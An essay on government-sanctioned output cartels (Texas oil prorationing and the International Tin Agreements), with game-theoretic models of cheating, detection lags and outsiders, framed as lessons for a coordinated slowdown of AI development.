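# Lessons from government-sanctioned production cartels for coordinated AI slowdowns

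## Why firms agree to produce less, and why they cheat

A cartel is an agreement among competing producers to limit what they sell or fix what they charge. Most countries now outlaw such agreements between private firms, but governments have also permitted, ordered and joined them in oil, tin, coffee, steel and farming. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development of AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Earlier agreements to limit output are good evidence of what a promise to slow down needs to last.

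### Permitted, compelled and state-run cartels

In a sanctioned cartel, competitors agree to limit output, and a government permits, orders or takes part in the agreement. Each member usually has a quota, which is the most it may produce, export or use in a set period.

Some governments merely permit cartels. Austria let firms register a cartel contract with a court from 1951 until it joined the European Union in 1995, and members could sue each other for breaking a registered contract. *Registered Cartels in Austria* (Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2015) analysed 80 such contracts between direct competitors. Finland also kept a register. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) counted 898 cartels on it and found that members mostly had to police themselves, because they could not be sure that a court would uphold the contract.

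Other governments force producers to limit their output. They set quotas and punish any producer that exceeds its quota, whether or not it wanted to take part. Several American states did this to oil companies starting in the 1930s, and Quebec does it to maple syrup producers.

In a third group, which includes OPEC and the old tin and coffee agreements, the members are states. Levenstein and Suslow (2008), in *International Cartels*, distinguish these from private cartels because a state may have much broader goals than profit and works under different constraints. A finance ministry short of revenue this year may care little about the price in five years. The members also can't easily turn to a court with authority over them, so they have to police one another, much as the Finnish firms did.

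### What restraint earns and what cheating earns

According to Levenstein and Suslow's reference entry *Cartels*, any cartel faces three problems from the start: coordination, cheating and entry by new producers. Identical firms have no reason to argue over who should cut production most, so an example with four of them sets coordination aside and makes cheating easy to see.

The price is 100 minus the four firms' total output, and each unit costs 20 to make. If the firms act together as a monopolist, they earn the most by producing 40 units in total, or 10 each. Without an agreement, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce, which economists call Cournot competition. If one firm cheats on the agreement, it chooses its most profitable output while the other three still produce 10 units each.

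| Situation | Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four keep to their quotas | 10 | 60 | 400 |
| Cournot competition | 16 | 36 | 256 |
| One firm cheats: the cheat | 25 | 45 | 625 |
| One firm cheats: each honest member | 10 | 45 | 250 |

A firm can profit by exceeding its quota by even one unit. An eleventh unit lowers the price from 60 to 59. The firm that sells it earns 429 instead of 400, while each of the others drops to 390. The group loses 1 in total, but the cheating firm gains 29 because the others bear most of the loss from the lower price. If the agreement lasted only one period, every firm would cheat.

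What can stop them is the future. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit a period from now. Let *T* be the detection lag, the number of periods between the start of cheating and its discovery. And suppose that the other members retaliate by returning to Cournot competition for good. A cheat then earns 625 for *T* periods and 256 in every period after that. In present value the first *T* periods carry a weight of 1 − d^T and all later ones a weight of d^T, so restraint pays if

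400 ≥ 625 × (1 − d^T) + 256 × d^T,

which rearranges to

d^T ≥ (625 − 400) / (625 − 256) ≈ 0.61.

At *d* = 0.95 a quarter, d^T is about 0.63 after nine quarters and 0.60 after ten, so the agreement survives a detection lag of up to nine quarters. The longest tolerable lag shortens quickly if members are less patient or think the agreement may end anyway, since both lower *d*. If members see a 5 per cent chance each quarter that the agreement will end for some unrelated reason, *d* falls to about 0.90 and the longest tolerable lag to four quarters. Members who expect a cartel to collapse soon therefore have a reason to cheat now. The tolerable lag also shortens as the number of firms grows. Under the same demand and costs, two firms could tolerate a lag of twelve quarters and ten firms only five, because each member of a larger group has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose.

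Permanent retaliation is also a strong assumption, since firms that have fought a price war usually want to make peace. If the members discover cheating after one quarter, two quarters of ordinary competition are enough to wipe out the cheater's gain. If they take a year to discover it, that competition has to last nine quarters, and it hurts the honest members throughout.

A government can deter cheating by fining producers that exceed their quotas, so that nobody has to start a price war. A fine of 30 on every unit over quota would make even the eleventh unit unprofitable if it were always levied, but the government would still need to know how much each firm produced.

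### Cheating in secret

The inequality takes the detection lag as given. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, the American economist George Stigler (1964) asked what determines it. He argued that policing a cartel is a problem of information, because a member who can break the agreement secretly earns more than one who keeps it. In the price-fixing cartels he had in mind, members cheated by quietly giving favoured customers a discount. Rivals could not see the discount, only that customers were leaving, which also happens for ordinary reasons. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but bad luck almost certainly doesn't explain losing 400 in 1,000, even though the rate is the same.

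Stigler calculated how much extra business a price-cutter could take from each rival before that rival should suspect anything. In a market of four sellers, where buyers return to their usual supplier 95 per cent of the time, a cheat facing 20 buyers can take about 11 per cent of a firm's normal sales from each rival. With 400 buyers the figure is about 2 per cent, because random losses even out over a large number of customers. Discounts are also harder to keep secret when there are many small buyers. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount, it has a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of 100. So collusion should work better against small buyers than against large ones, and best of all against governments that open sealed bids in public.

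Stigler thought that quotas could avoid much of this guesswork. If members can inspect one another's output, and a formula makes those who oversell compensate those who undersell, secret price cuts are no longer profitable. He noted that legal cartels widely used this method and that illegal ones had good reason to avoid it, because it leaves evidence in the production records. Consistent with this, Fink and colleagues found that the quota cartels among the Austrian contracts relied on regular reporting and on compensation for departures from quota, although the contracts show only what the firms intended. The Finnish plywood cartel went further, requiring members to report sales, deliveries and production twice a month and a certified auditor to confirm the figures twice a year. A firm that falsified its reports could therefore expect an audit within about six months, well under the nine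 quarters that the four-firm example allows.

Permission to collude openly helps firms mainly by letting them detect cheating sooner, but quotas are still hard to run. Hyytinen and colleagues found that when Finnish manufacturers could choose how to collude, 53 per cent of their cartels divided up territories or products and only 16 per cent set quotas. In a subsample of nationwide manufacturing cartels, those with quotas wrote more rules on monitoring, enforcement and fines than those that only fixed prices.

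### Slumps and booms

In Stigler's model, firms can observe quantities but not prices, as Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out. Much of the later theory assumes the reverse, that firms see the market price but not what their rivals produce. In the four-firm example, one firm's cheating lowers the price from 60 to 45. A slump that reduces what buyers will pay by 15 lowers the price by the same amount even when all four firms keep to the agreement, so a member who sees only the price cannot tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell.

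Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can survive in such a market. The members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to Cournot output for a fixed time, then resume their quotas. The threat deters cheating because overproduction makes these periods of lower profit more likely.

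In Green and Porter's model, nobody cheats, and every firm knows it. The firms understand that a low price means weak demand, but they start a price war anyway, because cheating would become worthwhile if low prices went unpunished. People often summarise this as slumps mistaken for cheating, which is how such a cartel looks from outside but not quite what happens in the model. Green and Porter give an illustration with weekly prices in which ten weeks of competition break out about once a year. Its numbers are close to estimates for the railroad cartel that divided the freight traffic between Chicago and New York in the 1880s while leaving each railroad to set its own rates. A cartel like that spends about a fifth of its time in price wars that no member has provoked. It may be worth producing somewhat more than the monopoly amount in normal times to make the wars rarer and shorter.

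A price war is weak evidence that a cartel has failed, because members who can't verify one another's output may respond to a slump with a price war even when nobody has cheated. Better information is worth paying for because it would let members avoid these price wars.

Booms cause trouble for a different reason, even when members can see what the others are doing. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, observed that the gain from cheating depends on current demand, while the punishment depends on later demand. Suppose that in the four-firm example demand jumps for one quarter, so that the price is 120 minus total output. If the members raise their quotas to share the new monopoly output, each earns 625 and a cheat would earn about 977. The gain from cheating rises from 225 to 352, but the loss after discovery is still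 144 a quarter. With a lag of one quarter, the minimum discount factor needed to deter cheating rises from 0.61 to 0.71. If the quotas stay at 10, the gain from cheating is 625 and the required discount factor is 0.81. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, the cartel restricts output less during booms to reduce the gain from cheating.

The result always holds for firms that choose quantities when demand and marginal cost are linear, as in this example. But the same paper gives a counterexample with a differently shaped demand curve, in which a boom weakens the temptation to cheat.

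Rotemberg and Saloner also examined the 1880s railroads and found that the worst price wars, in 1881, 1884 and 1885, fell in the three years when the railroads carried the most grain. Low rates attract freight, so the price wars could have caused the heavy traffic. Ice on the Great Lakes is better evidence, because it closed the competing shipping route regardless of what the railroads charged. Ice closed the route for 58 to 69 days of the April-to-December season in the three war years and for 35 to 58 days in the other four. That fits the theory, but 1883 had 58 days of ice and no price war, and seven years is a small sample.

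Each theory may well be right about a different kind of shock. Levenstein and Suslow's entry reports that predictable swings in demand do not generally undermine effective cartels, while unexpected shocks and rapid growth do. The effect of rapid growth is a little puzzling, because lasting growth also raises the future profits that a cheating firm would forfeit. Rapid growth probably undermines cartels partly because growing markets attract new producers.

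### Producers who never joined

An outsider, a producer not bound by the agreement, benefits from the high price without having to cheat. If the fourth firm in the example stays out and the other three keep to 10 units each, it will make 25 units and earn 625. The members will earn 250 each, slightly less than the 256 they would earn under ordinary competition. The three can do better by anticipating the outsider's response. Their best joint output is then 40 units, the outsider produces 20, and the price is 40. Each member earns 267, barely more than under ordinary competition. The outsider earns 400, the same as it would in a cartel of all four, so it has nothing to gain by joining.

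How much this matters in a larger market depends on the cartel's share and on how strongly outsiders respond to price. The cartel sells whatever buyers want at a given price minus what outsiders supply. When the price rises, it therefore loses sales twice, once to buyers who go without and once to outsiders who expand. If *s* is the cartel's share of the market, the elasticity of demand that it faces, meaning the percentage of its sales that it loses when the price rises by 1 per cent, is

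(demand elasticity + (1 − s) × outsiders' supply elasticity) / s.

If demand has an elasticity of 0.2, typical of a good that buyers find hard to replace, and outsiders' supply has an elasticity of 0.5, a cartel with 80 per cent of the market faces an elasticity of 0.375. When it raises the price by 1 per cent, it loses less than 0.4 per cent of its sales volume, so its revenue rises. With 40 per cent of the market, it faces an elasticity of 1.25, and the same price rise reduces its revenue. In this example, the cartel needs a share above about 47 per cent to gain revenue by raising the price. Somewhat below that share, it can still increase its profit because a smaller output costs less to make, but a government that depends on export revenue has no reason to restrict output.

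The share a cartel needs for restraint to raise its revenue also rises over time. In the first year, outsiders can do little more than run their existing mines or plantations harder. Later, they can open new ones, and a high cartel price pays for the investment. If their supply elasticity rises from 0.5 to 2, the required share goes from 47 to 73 per cent, while the new mines and plantations reduce the share the cartel has.

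## Texas and the American oil quotas, 1931 to 1972

For about forty years, the main oil-producing states of the United States limited how much producers could pump, and federal law barred oil pumped above those limits from crossing state lines. *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (Libecap 1989) describes this as a government-sponsored cartel that fixed the price of crude oil traded between states. Its most important regulator was the Railroad Commission of Texas, a body of three elected members that the state had created to regulate railways and later put in charge of oil. According to *Origins of the Texas Railroad Commission's Power to Control Production of Petroleum*, the Commission controlled 35 to 45 per cent of American oil and gas output between 1930 and the 1970s.

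### The East Texas field

In October 1930 a promoter named Columbus Joiner struck oil in East Texas on land that experts considered worthless. By the end of January 1931, two more wells had shown that he had found the largest oil field in the world (Foshee, *Someone get the Governor an Aspirin*, 2003). The field was about 45 miles long. It originally held at least a quarter of the country's oil reserves, according to testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937).

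Under the rule of capture in American law, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface. Oil moves through porous rock towards the low pressure around a well, so a landowner could drain oil from under the neighbours' land, and the neighbours could protect themselves only by drilling too. A firm that holds back in the four-firm example loses some sales, but a producer that held back in East Texas also lost oil to its neighbours.

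Fast pumping also wasted oil. Dissolved gas and the water beneath the oil push it up the well, and if the pressure drops too quickly, much of the oil stays trapped in the rock. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites a federal estimate from the 1920s that competitive pumping recovered 20 to 25 per cent of a field's oil, while controlled pumping could recover 85 to 90 per cent.

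By August 1931 the field was producing 738,000 barrels a day. According to Foshee, the average price of crude fell from 95 cents a barrel in January to about 14 cents in August. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* puts the lowest price in East Texas at two cents. Producing a barrel cost about 80 cents on average.

Producers elsewhere had sometimes limited output without being forced to. Libecap and Wiggins compared five large fields discovered between 1926 and 1930. They measured the concentration of well ownership in each field as the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration.

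| Field | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms | What it took to limit output |
|---|---|---|
| Yates, Texas | 1.9 | A private agreement within two months |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | A private agreement at first, state quotas after a year |
| Hendrick, Texas | 10.0 | State quotas |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 14.0 | State quotas |
| East Texas | 64.6 | Troops in 1931, federal controls from 1933 |

Five fields is a small sample, but neither drilling costs nor field size fits the pattern as closely. The success at Yates may also have been less complete than it appears in the table. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that several large companies stayed out of the agreement and that overproduction continued.

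East Texas had more than 1,000 firms by early 1933, and the small ones had good reason to resist quotas, because much of their oil came from under other people's land. Seven firms that sued the Railroad Commission held only 94 acres between them but produced 50,000 barrels a day, or about 500 barrels an acre, when the field averaged 10. Libecap and Wiggins found more than 50 firms in lawsuits against the quotas or on lists of violators from 1931 to 1933, and only one of them was among the field's 24 largest.

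### From a forecast to an allowable

The Commission's remedy was prorationing, which means setting a production total for a field or a state and dividing it among the wells. Its first order for East Texas, in April 1931, limited the field to 160,000 barrels a day, and producers ignored it. From 1933, prorationing was a monthly process, and each round started in Washington.

The federal Bureau of Mines estimated how much gasoline, fuel oil, kerosene and other products Americans would buy the next month, and used that to estimate how much crude oil refiners would need. It then divided the crude oil estimate among the producing states. As Libecap explains, each state received its figure, along with data on current output and stocks, in time to set its own production limit for the month.

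The Bureau's figure was only advice. The Railroad Commission heard testimony at a public hearing and then chose a total for Texas. It divided the total among the fields, and each field's share among its wells. A well's quota was called its "allowable".

The formula for dividing a field's share among its wells varied by field. In the Hawkins field in 1944, the Commission divided half equally among the wells and half by acreage, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959*. In East Texas, it used each well's potential. Ernest Thompson, one of the commissioners, told the Senate Finance Committee in 1937 that a well was allowed to produce each day 2.32 per cent of what it could produce in an hour at full flow. A well capable of 1,000 barrels an hour was therefore allowed 23 barrels a day.

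Later the Commission stated the allowable as a number of producing days per month. Time magazine reported that when stocks piled up in the late 1950s, the Commission cut the figure for March from eleven days to nine, the lowest it had set until then and only 29 per cent of the month. Most firms spread the permitted hours over the month and pumped for part of each day, rather than leaving their wells idle for the other 22 days.

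Adjusting the quotas to demand also helped to avoid the price wars that slumps cause in Green and Porter's model, because the regulators cut every producer's output in advance.

### Hot oil

Producers called oil pumped above the allowable "hot oil". For the first few years Texas could do little to stop it, partly because the Commission's legal authority was weak. In July 1931 a federal court ruled that Texas law let the Commission prevent only physical waste, such as damage to a reservoir, and that limiting output to support the price was price fixing.

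In August about 1,200 producers met in Tyler and asked the governor, Ross Sterling, to declare martial law in the field. Sterling, a former president of Humble Oil, sent 1,100 National Guard soldiers, who shut down every well in the field within a day. The Commission then let the field produce 400,000 barrels a day, with a limit of 225 per well. The price rose from two cents to 85 cents almost immediately, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

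Even while soldiers enforced the quotas, operators pumped more than they were allowed, and many of the Commission's inspectors took bribes to ignore it. *Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime* describes night pumping, hidden pipelines and a secret store of oil that ran out through bathroom taps. In February 1932 a federal judge stopped the troops from enforcing quotas. Court injunctions suspended all 19 of the Commission's prorationing orders that year, and operators with shotguns met the inspectors who still came.

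The Texas legislature gave way in November 1932 and let the Commission limit production to market demand. The Commission then had the legal authority to set limits but lacked the means to enforce its orders. East Texas output peaked in May 1933 at 1.07 million barrels a day, and the price fell as low as four cents a barrel.

Hot oil, which was pumped in excess of state quotas, was worth producing because buyers in other states would take it and Texas had no power over interstate trade. In June 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law, authorised the President to ban interstate shipments of hot oil, and Roosevelt did so in July. Federal rules required every producer to swear each month to its quota, daily output and deliveries. Refiners and shippers had to swear to what they had received and from whom, so investigators could compare the two sets of figures. Officials also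 measured the oil in storage tanks and dug up pipelines.

A refiner and several producers sued, and in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban. Congress had let the President decide whether to prohibit the shipments without setting a policy to guide him, and the Court held that this gave him the power to legislate. The case also exposed confusion about the rules. An executive order of September 1933 had deleted the clause in the federal oil code that made exceeding a quota an offence. The trial court later barred officials from enforcing that clause, and neither the judge nor the parties knew it no longer existed.

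Congress replaced the ban in 46 days. The Connally Hot Oil Act of February 1935 itself prohibited interstate shipment of oil produced in violation of state law, so the President no longer had to decide whether to impose a ban. The Act also covered anything made from hot oil, so refineries could not evade the ban by turning the oil into gasoline. Violators faced fines of up to $2,000 or six months in prison, and the government could seize the oil. The Act gave consumers some protection by requiring the President to suspend the ban if he found that it was causing a shortage.

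### Checking shipments instead of wells

The Commission first tried to watch each well. Thompson told the Senate Finance Committee that this became impossible once the field had five or six thousand wells. The Commission then watched the pipelines, tank cars and trucks instead, and forbade anyone to move oil without a document tracing it to a particular well on a particular day.

The railways objected that state and federal rules conflicted. Texas threatened them with a penalty of $1,000 a day if they carried oil without the document, while federal regulators threatened them with a $1,000 penalty if they refused a shipment. The Connally Act solved this by protecting carriers that turned away suspect oil.

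From March 1935 anyone shipping oil out of East Texas needed a certificate from a federal board in Kilgore. In the fiscal year before the 1937 hearing, the board and its investigative agency received 6,207 applications covering 225 million barrels. They refused approval for about 1 per cent of the oil. Checking cost a tenth of a cent per barrel, and the whole federal operation employed 78 people. The government brought 98 criminal cases that year, and 61 ended in guilty pleas and fines.

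Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, acknowledged to the senators that the low refusal rate did not show how much hot oil producers would have shipped without the checks. The gasoline market is better evidence. E. B. Swanson, one of Ickes's officials, testified that hot gasoline had sold for half a cent to a cent or more below legal gasoline and had set off price wars across the Middle West. Complaints about the price wars died away after an earlier federal board began checking shipments in October 1934. Independent refiners that had been losing as much as 20 cents a barrel began to make small profits around March 1935. Swanson and Ickes had an interest in praising the Act because they wanted Congress to renew it, but Swanson relied on the refiners' own accounts.

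Certificates nearly eliminated the detection lag for oil that left the state, because officials checked its origin before the sale. With certificates, producers also had little reason to pump hot oil, because they could neither ship it nor keep the proceeds. Texas kept two or three million barrels of hot oil under seal and auctioned it in batches, and one batch of 156,000 barrels brought the state $156,000.

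The system lasted. Four federal courts upheld the Act in 1937 (Jasinski 2010, *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935*). The Kilgore board later opened other offices in Texas and Louisiana, and its successor was still checking compliance in 1963, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*.

### The other states

The Connally Act enforced whatever production limit a state had chosen, but it didn't stop a state from choosing a high limit and leaving its neighbours to support the price. In 1935 several states formed the Interstate Oil Compact with the consent of Congress, and by early 1937 its members were Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas, New Mexico, Louisiana and Michigan. Members promised to pass laws against physical waste and keep them in force.

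The compact set no quotas, and Article V stated that its purpose was not to fix prices. According to Libecap, this was because the members feared federal antitrust law, and Texas feared that formal rules tying output to demand would transfer control of its oil from the Railroad Commission to the compact.

The states therefore coordinated through Bureau of Mines forecasts and pressure on one another. Ickes said they had generally followed the Bureau's recommendations but did not feel bound by them. The five states that limited their output in this way produced 73 per cent of the country's oil. Texas did not always match the Bureau's figure, and Thompson blamed the Bureau for failing to keep up with the economic recovery. California sent a representative to the compact's meetings but had no prorationing law.

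Illinois was a more pressing problem, because new fields there began producing in the late 1930s outside the quota system. They contributed to a 36 per cent rise in American oil reserves between 1938 and 1939, which would have sent prices down sharply without controls. Illinois producers eventually supported stricter limits, partly because they feared that the federal government would otherwise intervene. The same fear had helped unite Texans behind the Railroad Commission in 1933, when Ickes sought power to regulate production and set prices nationwide.

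Libecap found that the states spread the cuts among themselves, and that political pressure kept Texas, despite its large share of output, from acting as the swing producer and varying its own production to balance the market for everyone. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Libecap and Smith, 2001) likewise concludes that Texas had only limited room to adjust its total. Its commissioners had to win elections, and a deep cut to help producers in Oklahoma would not have been popular at home.

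### Wells that nobody needed

Within Texas, the cuts fell mainly on the best wells. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Texas Administrative Code* still classifies holding a "marginal well" below a set minimum as waste, and forbids any order that would do so. Marginal wells are small, often old, and usually expensive to run. Every reduction in the state total therefore had to come from wells that could produce more cheaply. Libecap found that quotas shifted output from low-cost to high-cost producers and raised the industry's costs.

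Quotas per well did even more damage in East Texas, because owners got another quota for each well they drilled. In September 1931 the owner of a new well could sell 225 barrels a day from it. At 85 cents a barrel, that brought in about $190 a day, enough to pay back the $26,000 drilling cost in under five months, before royalties and running costs. The Commission was aiming for a fixed total, so the new well's output came out of everyone else's quotas.

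For the next year and a half, firms drilled an average of 110 wells a week. By December 1932 the allowable per well had fallen from 225 barrels to 37. Texas law guaranteed 40 barrels to wells that needed a pump, so firms installed pumps, at $3,500 each, on wells that flowed without them. Libecap and Wiggins cite engineers' testimony to Congress that 3,000 wells could have drained the field and that the quota rules helped cause the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary ones. At $26,000 each, those cost about $600 million.

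Libecap and Wiggins argue that Texas set quotas per well because small firms would not otherwise have accepted any limit. Quotas based on acreage would have removed the reason to drill extra wells, and the few firms at Yates adopted them in their private agreement. In East Texas, however, small firms held 85 per cent of the leases, and acreage quotas would have ended their profits from draining neighbouring land. Many of them challenged even the quotas per well in court.

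Estimates of prorationing's overall costs and benefits vary enormously. The economist Morris Adelman calculated in 1964 that it raised the cost of American oil by $4 billion a year. Industry sources in the late 1940s claimed that it saved about $10 billion a year by making 100,000 wells unnecessary in four states. That seems far too high, since Texas had only 182,000 producing wells in total a decade later.

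### Conservation or price fixing?

Officials defended the quotas as conservation, and in East Texas they had strong evidence. In the 15 days after 25 April 1933, when producers pumped with almost no restraint, the field produced 12 million barrels and its pressure fell by 65 pounds per square inch. Over the next three and a half years of controlled production, it produced 526 million barrels and its pressure fell by 64 pounds. Thompson told the senators that experts had doubled their estimate of the recoverable oil, from two billion barrels to four billion. The field has since produced six billion, according to the East Texas Oil Museum, though better equipment presumably helped.

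Libecap and Wiggins report a study of 20 fields in four states. Fifteen years after discovery, fields found before regulation were producing 8.6 per cent of their peak output, while fields found after regulation were producing 73.9 per cent. Part of that difference arises because quotas also held down peak output, so the figures overstate how well regulation preserved the oil.

Opponents said conservation was a pretext. According to the Texas Observer's *Background of the Oil Majors' Texas Power* (1959), some independent producers called the 1931 shutdown "organized thievery". Oklahoma's governor sent troops into his state's fields that August and said they would stay until oil reached a dollar a barrel. Thompson assured the Senate that "We never discuss price in our oil regulations", but by then Texas law treated production above market demand as a form of waste. At the same hearing, Ickes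 praised the Connally Act for steadying gasoline markets.

The price buyers posted for East Texas crude rose from 50 cents a barrel in June 1933 to a dollar at the end of September, and stayed there until January 1936. Gasoline prices rose much less. The average price before tax in 50 cities went from 13.2 cents a gallon in March 1935 to 14 cents in December 1936.

The two purposes call for different limits. A limit that protects a reservoir depends on its geology, while one that supports the price has to follow demand. In East Texas in 1937, geology seems to have set the limit. Engineers thought that 425,000 to 450,000 barrels a day would keep the pressure roughly constant, and Ickes said that buyers might have taken far more. By the late 1950s the Commission was limiting the whole state to nine days of production a month because storage tanks were full. The reservoirs had not become more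 fragile, so those cuts were mainly meant to support the price.

### Foreign oil and the end of spare capacity

Controlling American producers was enough while Americans bought little foreign oil. Crude imports rose from 2 per cent of domestic production in 1937 to 11 per cent in 1955. State regulators, led by the Railroad Commission, lobbied Congress for import controls. After the July allowable was cut to 13 days, associations of independent producers sent telegrams to Washington blaming foreign oil, Time reported.

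Eleven per cent was enough to matter because foreign producers had plenty of cheap oil and could expand quickly. Suppose that American producers had 90 per cent of the market, that demand had an elasticity of 0.2, and that foreign supply had an elasticity of 10. The formula for a cartel facing outsiders then gives an elasticity of 1.33 for demand for American producers' oil. Because this is above 1, raising the price would have reduced their revenue. A fixed limit on imports lowers the elasticity to 0.22, because foreigners can no longer sell more when the price rises. These elasticities are only illustrative, but they show why the domestic quotas came to depend on import limits.

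President Eisenhower made import limits compulsory in 1959. In World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities*, a former oil company planner recalled that in the 1960s the federal government issued monthly tickets allowing refineries to buy a set amount of foreign crude, while the states set a percentage allowable for domestic wells to meet the rest of demand. The import limits restricted foreign producers' access to the cartel's customers, even though those producers had not joined the cartel.

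The quotas ended without a price war. American demand caught up with what the wells could produce, and in 1972 the Railroad Commission of Texas let fields run at their maximum efficient rates every day of the year, according to *Railroad Commission Milestones*. The geological limit remained, but the market limit was no longer needed because there was no surplus to hold back.

The idle wells had also served as a reserve that Texas could tap when supplies failed elsewhere. When Arab exporters imposed an oil embargo in October 1973, Texas was for the first time unable to make up a world shortage. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, now had the power to raise prices by withholding oil.

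## The International Tin Agreements, 1956 to 1985

The Connally Act worked because one government controlled the state lines that hot oil had to cross. Tin-mining countries had no government above them, so from 1956 they limited their exports through treaties that tin-buying countries also signed. There were six of these International Tin Agreements, the last of which ended in 1989. The International Tin Council in London ran them, and also bought and sold tin to keep its price within a chosen range. According to McFadden (1986), in *The Collapse of Tin*, many people considered the arrangement the world's most successful commodity pact until the Council ran out of money in October 1985.

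### Two blocs and a price band

The first agreement had six producing members, including Malaya, Indonesia, Thailand and Bolivia, and nine consuming members. According to Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, the producing members mined about 90 per cent of the world's tin, while the consuming members used only about half. Each bloc had 1,000 votes and divided them among its members by their importance in the market. Most major decisions came to require two-thirds of the votes in each bloc, so a large producer such as Malaysia could block a change alone.

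Importing countries had some reason to join a scheme that could raise the price they paid. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, explains that they expected export limits to be temporary and the Council to sell tin when it was scarce. The treaty promised them adequate supplies at "reasonable prices" but did not define "reasonable". In 1965 the members added the aim of raising developing countries' export earnings, which was hard to combine with a price that suited buyers.

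The Council had two tools, a quota on each producing member's exports and a buffer stock of tin. The stock's manager bought tin to hold the price up and sold it to hold the price down. At first, only the producing members had to contribute to the stock, in cash or metal.

### One intervention in numbers

The Spectator (1968) reported the rules that the manager was then following:

| Market price per ton | What the manager did |
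|---|---|
| £1,633 | Had to sell |
| £1,516 to £1,633 | Could sell |
| £1,400 to £1,516 | Nothing |
| £1,283 to £1,400 | Could buy |
| £1,283 | Had to buy all the tin on offer |

He had £30 million, including a £10 million bank credit line. At the floor price, he could buy about 23,400 tons, or seven weeks of world consumption.

Suppose that at £1,283 a ton the mines sold 2,000 tons a month more than users wanted, a surplus of about 13 per cent of world output. The manager would spend £2.6 million a month buying the surplus and run out of money within a year. To hold the floor price after that, the Council would have to cut exports by the same amount, or about 15 per cent for members with 90 per cent of world output.

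If demand then recovered and the price reached the ceiling, the manager could sell each ton for £350 more than he had paid. The profit on a full stock would be about £8 million before interest and storage costs. The early agreements made money this way because the price of tin was generally rising.

The Council defended the floor better than the ceiling. Rogers reports that before 1985 the price fell below the floor only twice, briefly, but exceeded the ceiling more often. He attributes this partly to the export quotas, which supported the price without adding tin to the Council's stock, so the manager had too little to sell when tin became scarce. Mallory counts 79 months in the first 23 years when the price was outside the band. Smith and Schink, two economists he cites, gave the United States more credit than the Council for what stability there was. The United States sold tin from a strategic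 stockpile much larger than the Council's.

Rising prices also hid a weakness in the design. If the Council raised its band too slowly while the price was rising, the manager sold all his tin and the price rose above the ceiling, but he was left with cash. When the price was falling, lowering the band too slowly left him with no cash and a large stock of tin that was losing value.

### Too much tin

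The second case began around 1980. World production of tin metal exceeded consumption by about 110,000 tonnes between 1978 and 1983. In 1981, as the world entered a severe recession, users bought only 85 per cent of what smelters produced. The Council still raised its price band late that year.

One reason was that Malaysia had been secretly buying tin to push the price up, in response to American stockpile sales. In 1986 it admitted losing millions of dollars. Mallory argues that the purchases encouraged mines everywhere to keep producing and led the Council to choose a price floor it couldn't defend.

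Multinational Monitor's *Tin Producers and Buyers Battle on the International Market* (1982) reported that Malaysia's minister for primary industries had publicly accused the United States of flooding the market. American tin sales came to 13,000 tonnes from 1981 to 1983, about a quarter of what the buffer stock bought in 1982 and 1983. The sales did harm, but they had almost stopped by 1984, so they can't have been the main cause of the default in October 1985.

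High prices had also led users to manage with less tin. Tinplate, the coated steel in food and drink cans, faced competition from aluminium and plastics, and its share of tin use in six industrial countries fell from 39 per cent in 1976 to 28 per cent in 1986. Rogers thinks the supported price contributed to this, although slow industrial growth mattered more in some countries. Lower prices after 1985 did little to bring customers back, either because users had changed their methods permanently or because price had never been their main reason for switching.

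The Council imposed strict export quotas in April 1982 to support the floor price. For three years members kept their exports almost 40 per cent below the earlier level. Brazil had refused to join and had the world's cheapest mines. It had produced 6,645 tonnes in 1979, and in 1984 its exports rose by more than half to 14,278 tonnes, over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in South-East Asia sold about the same amount. Evasion was hard to stop because most tin came from many small producers. The quotas also made smuggling profitable, because they held the price up and left legal producers with tin they couldn't export.

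The members' share of world production fell from 74 per cent in 1980 to 52 per cent in 1984, partly because Brazil produced more. Bolivia, a major producer, also left in 1982, and the members were cutting their own sales. A 40 per cent cut would have lowered a 74 per cent share to about 63 per cent even if nobody else had produced more. The smaller share weakened the cartel to the same degree whatever the cause. The table applies the formula for a cartel facing outsiders, again assuming a demand elasticity of 0.2. As before, a figure above 1 means a higher price reduces the members' revenue.

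| Members' share of production | Outsiders respond weakly (elasticity 0.5) | Outsiders have time to open mines (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent, late 1950s | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 74 per cent, 1980 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 52 per cent, 1984 | 0.85 | 2.23 |

With these illustrative elasticities, the members' figure was already close to 1 in 1980 once outsiders had time to invest, and well past it by 1984. Texas had faced a similar problem with foreign oil, which Washington solved by limiting imports. The tin agreement controlled only its members' exports and the manager's purchases, so Brazilian tin could still reach the market.

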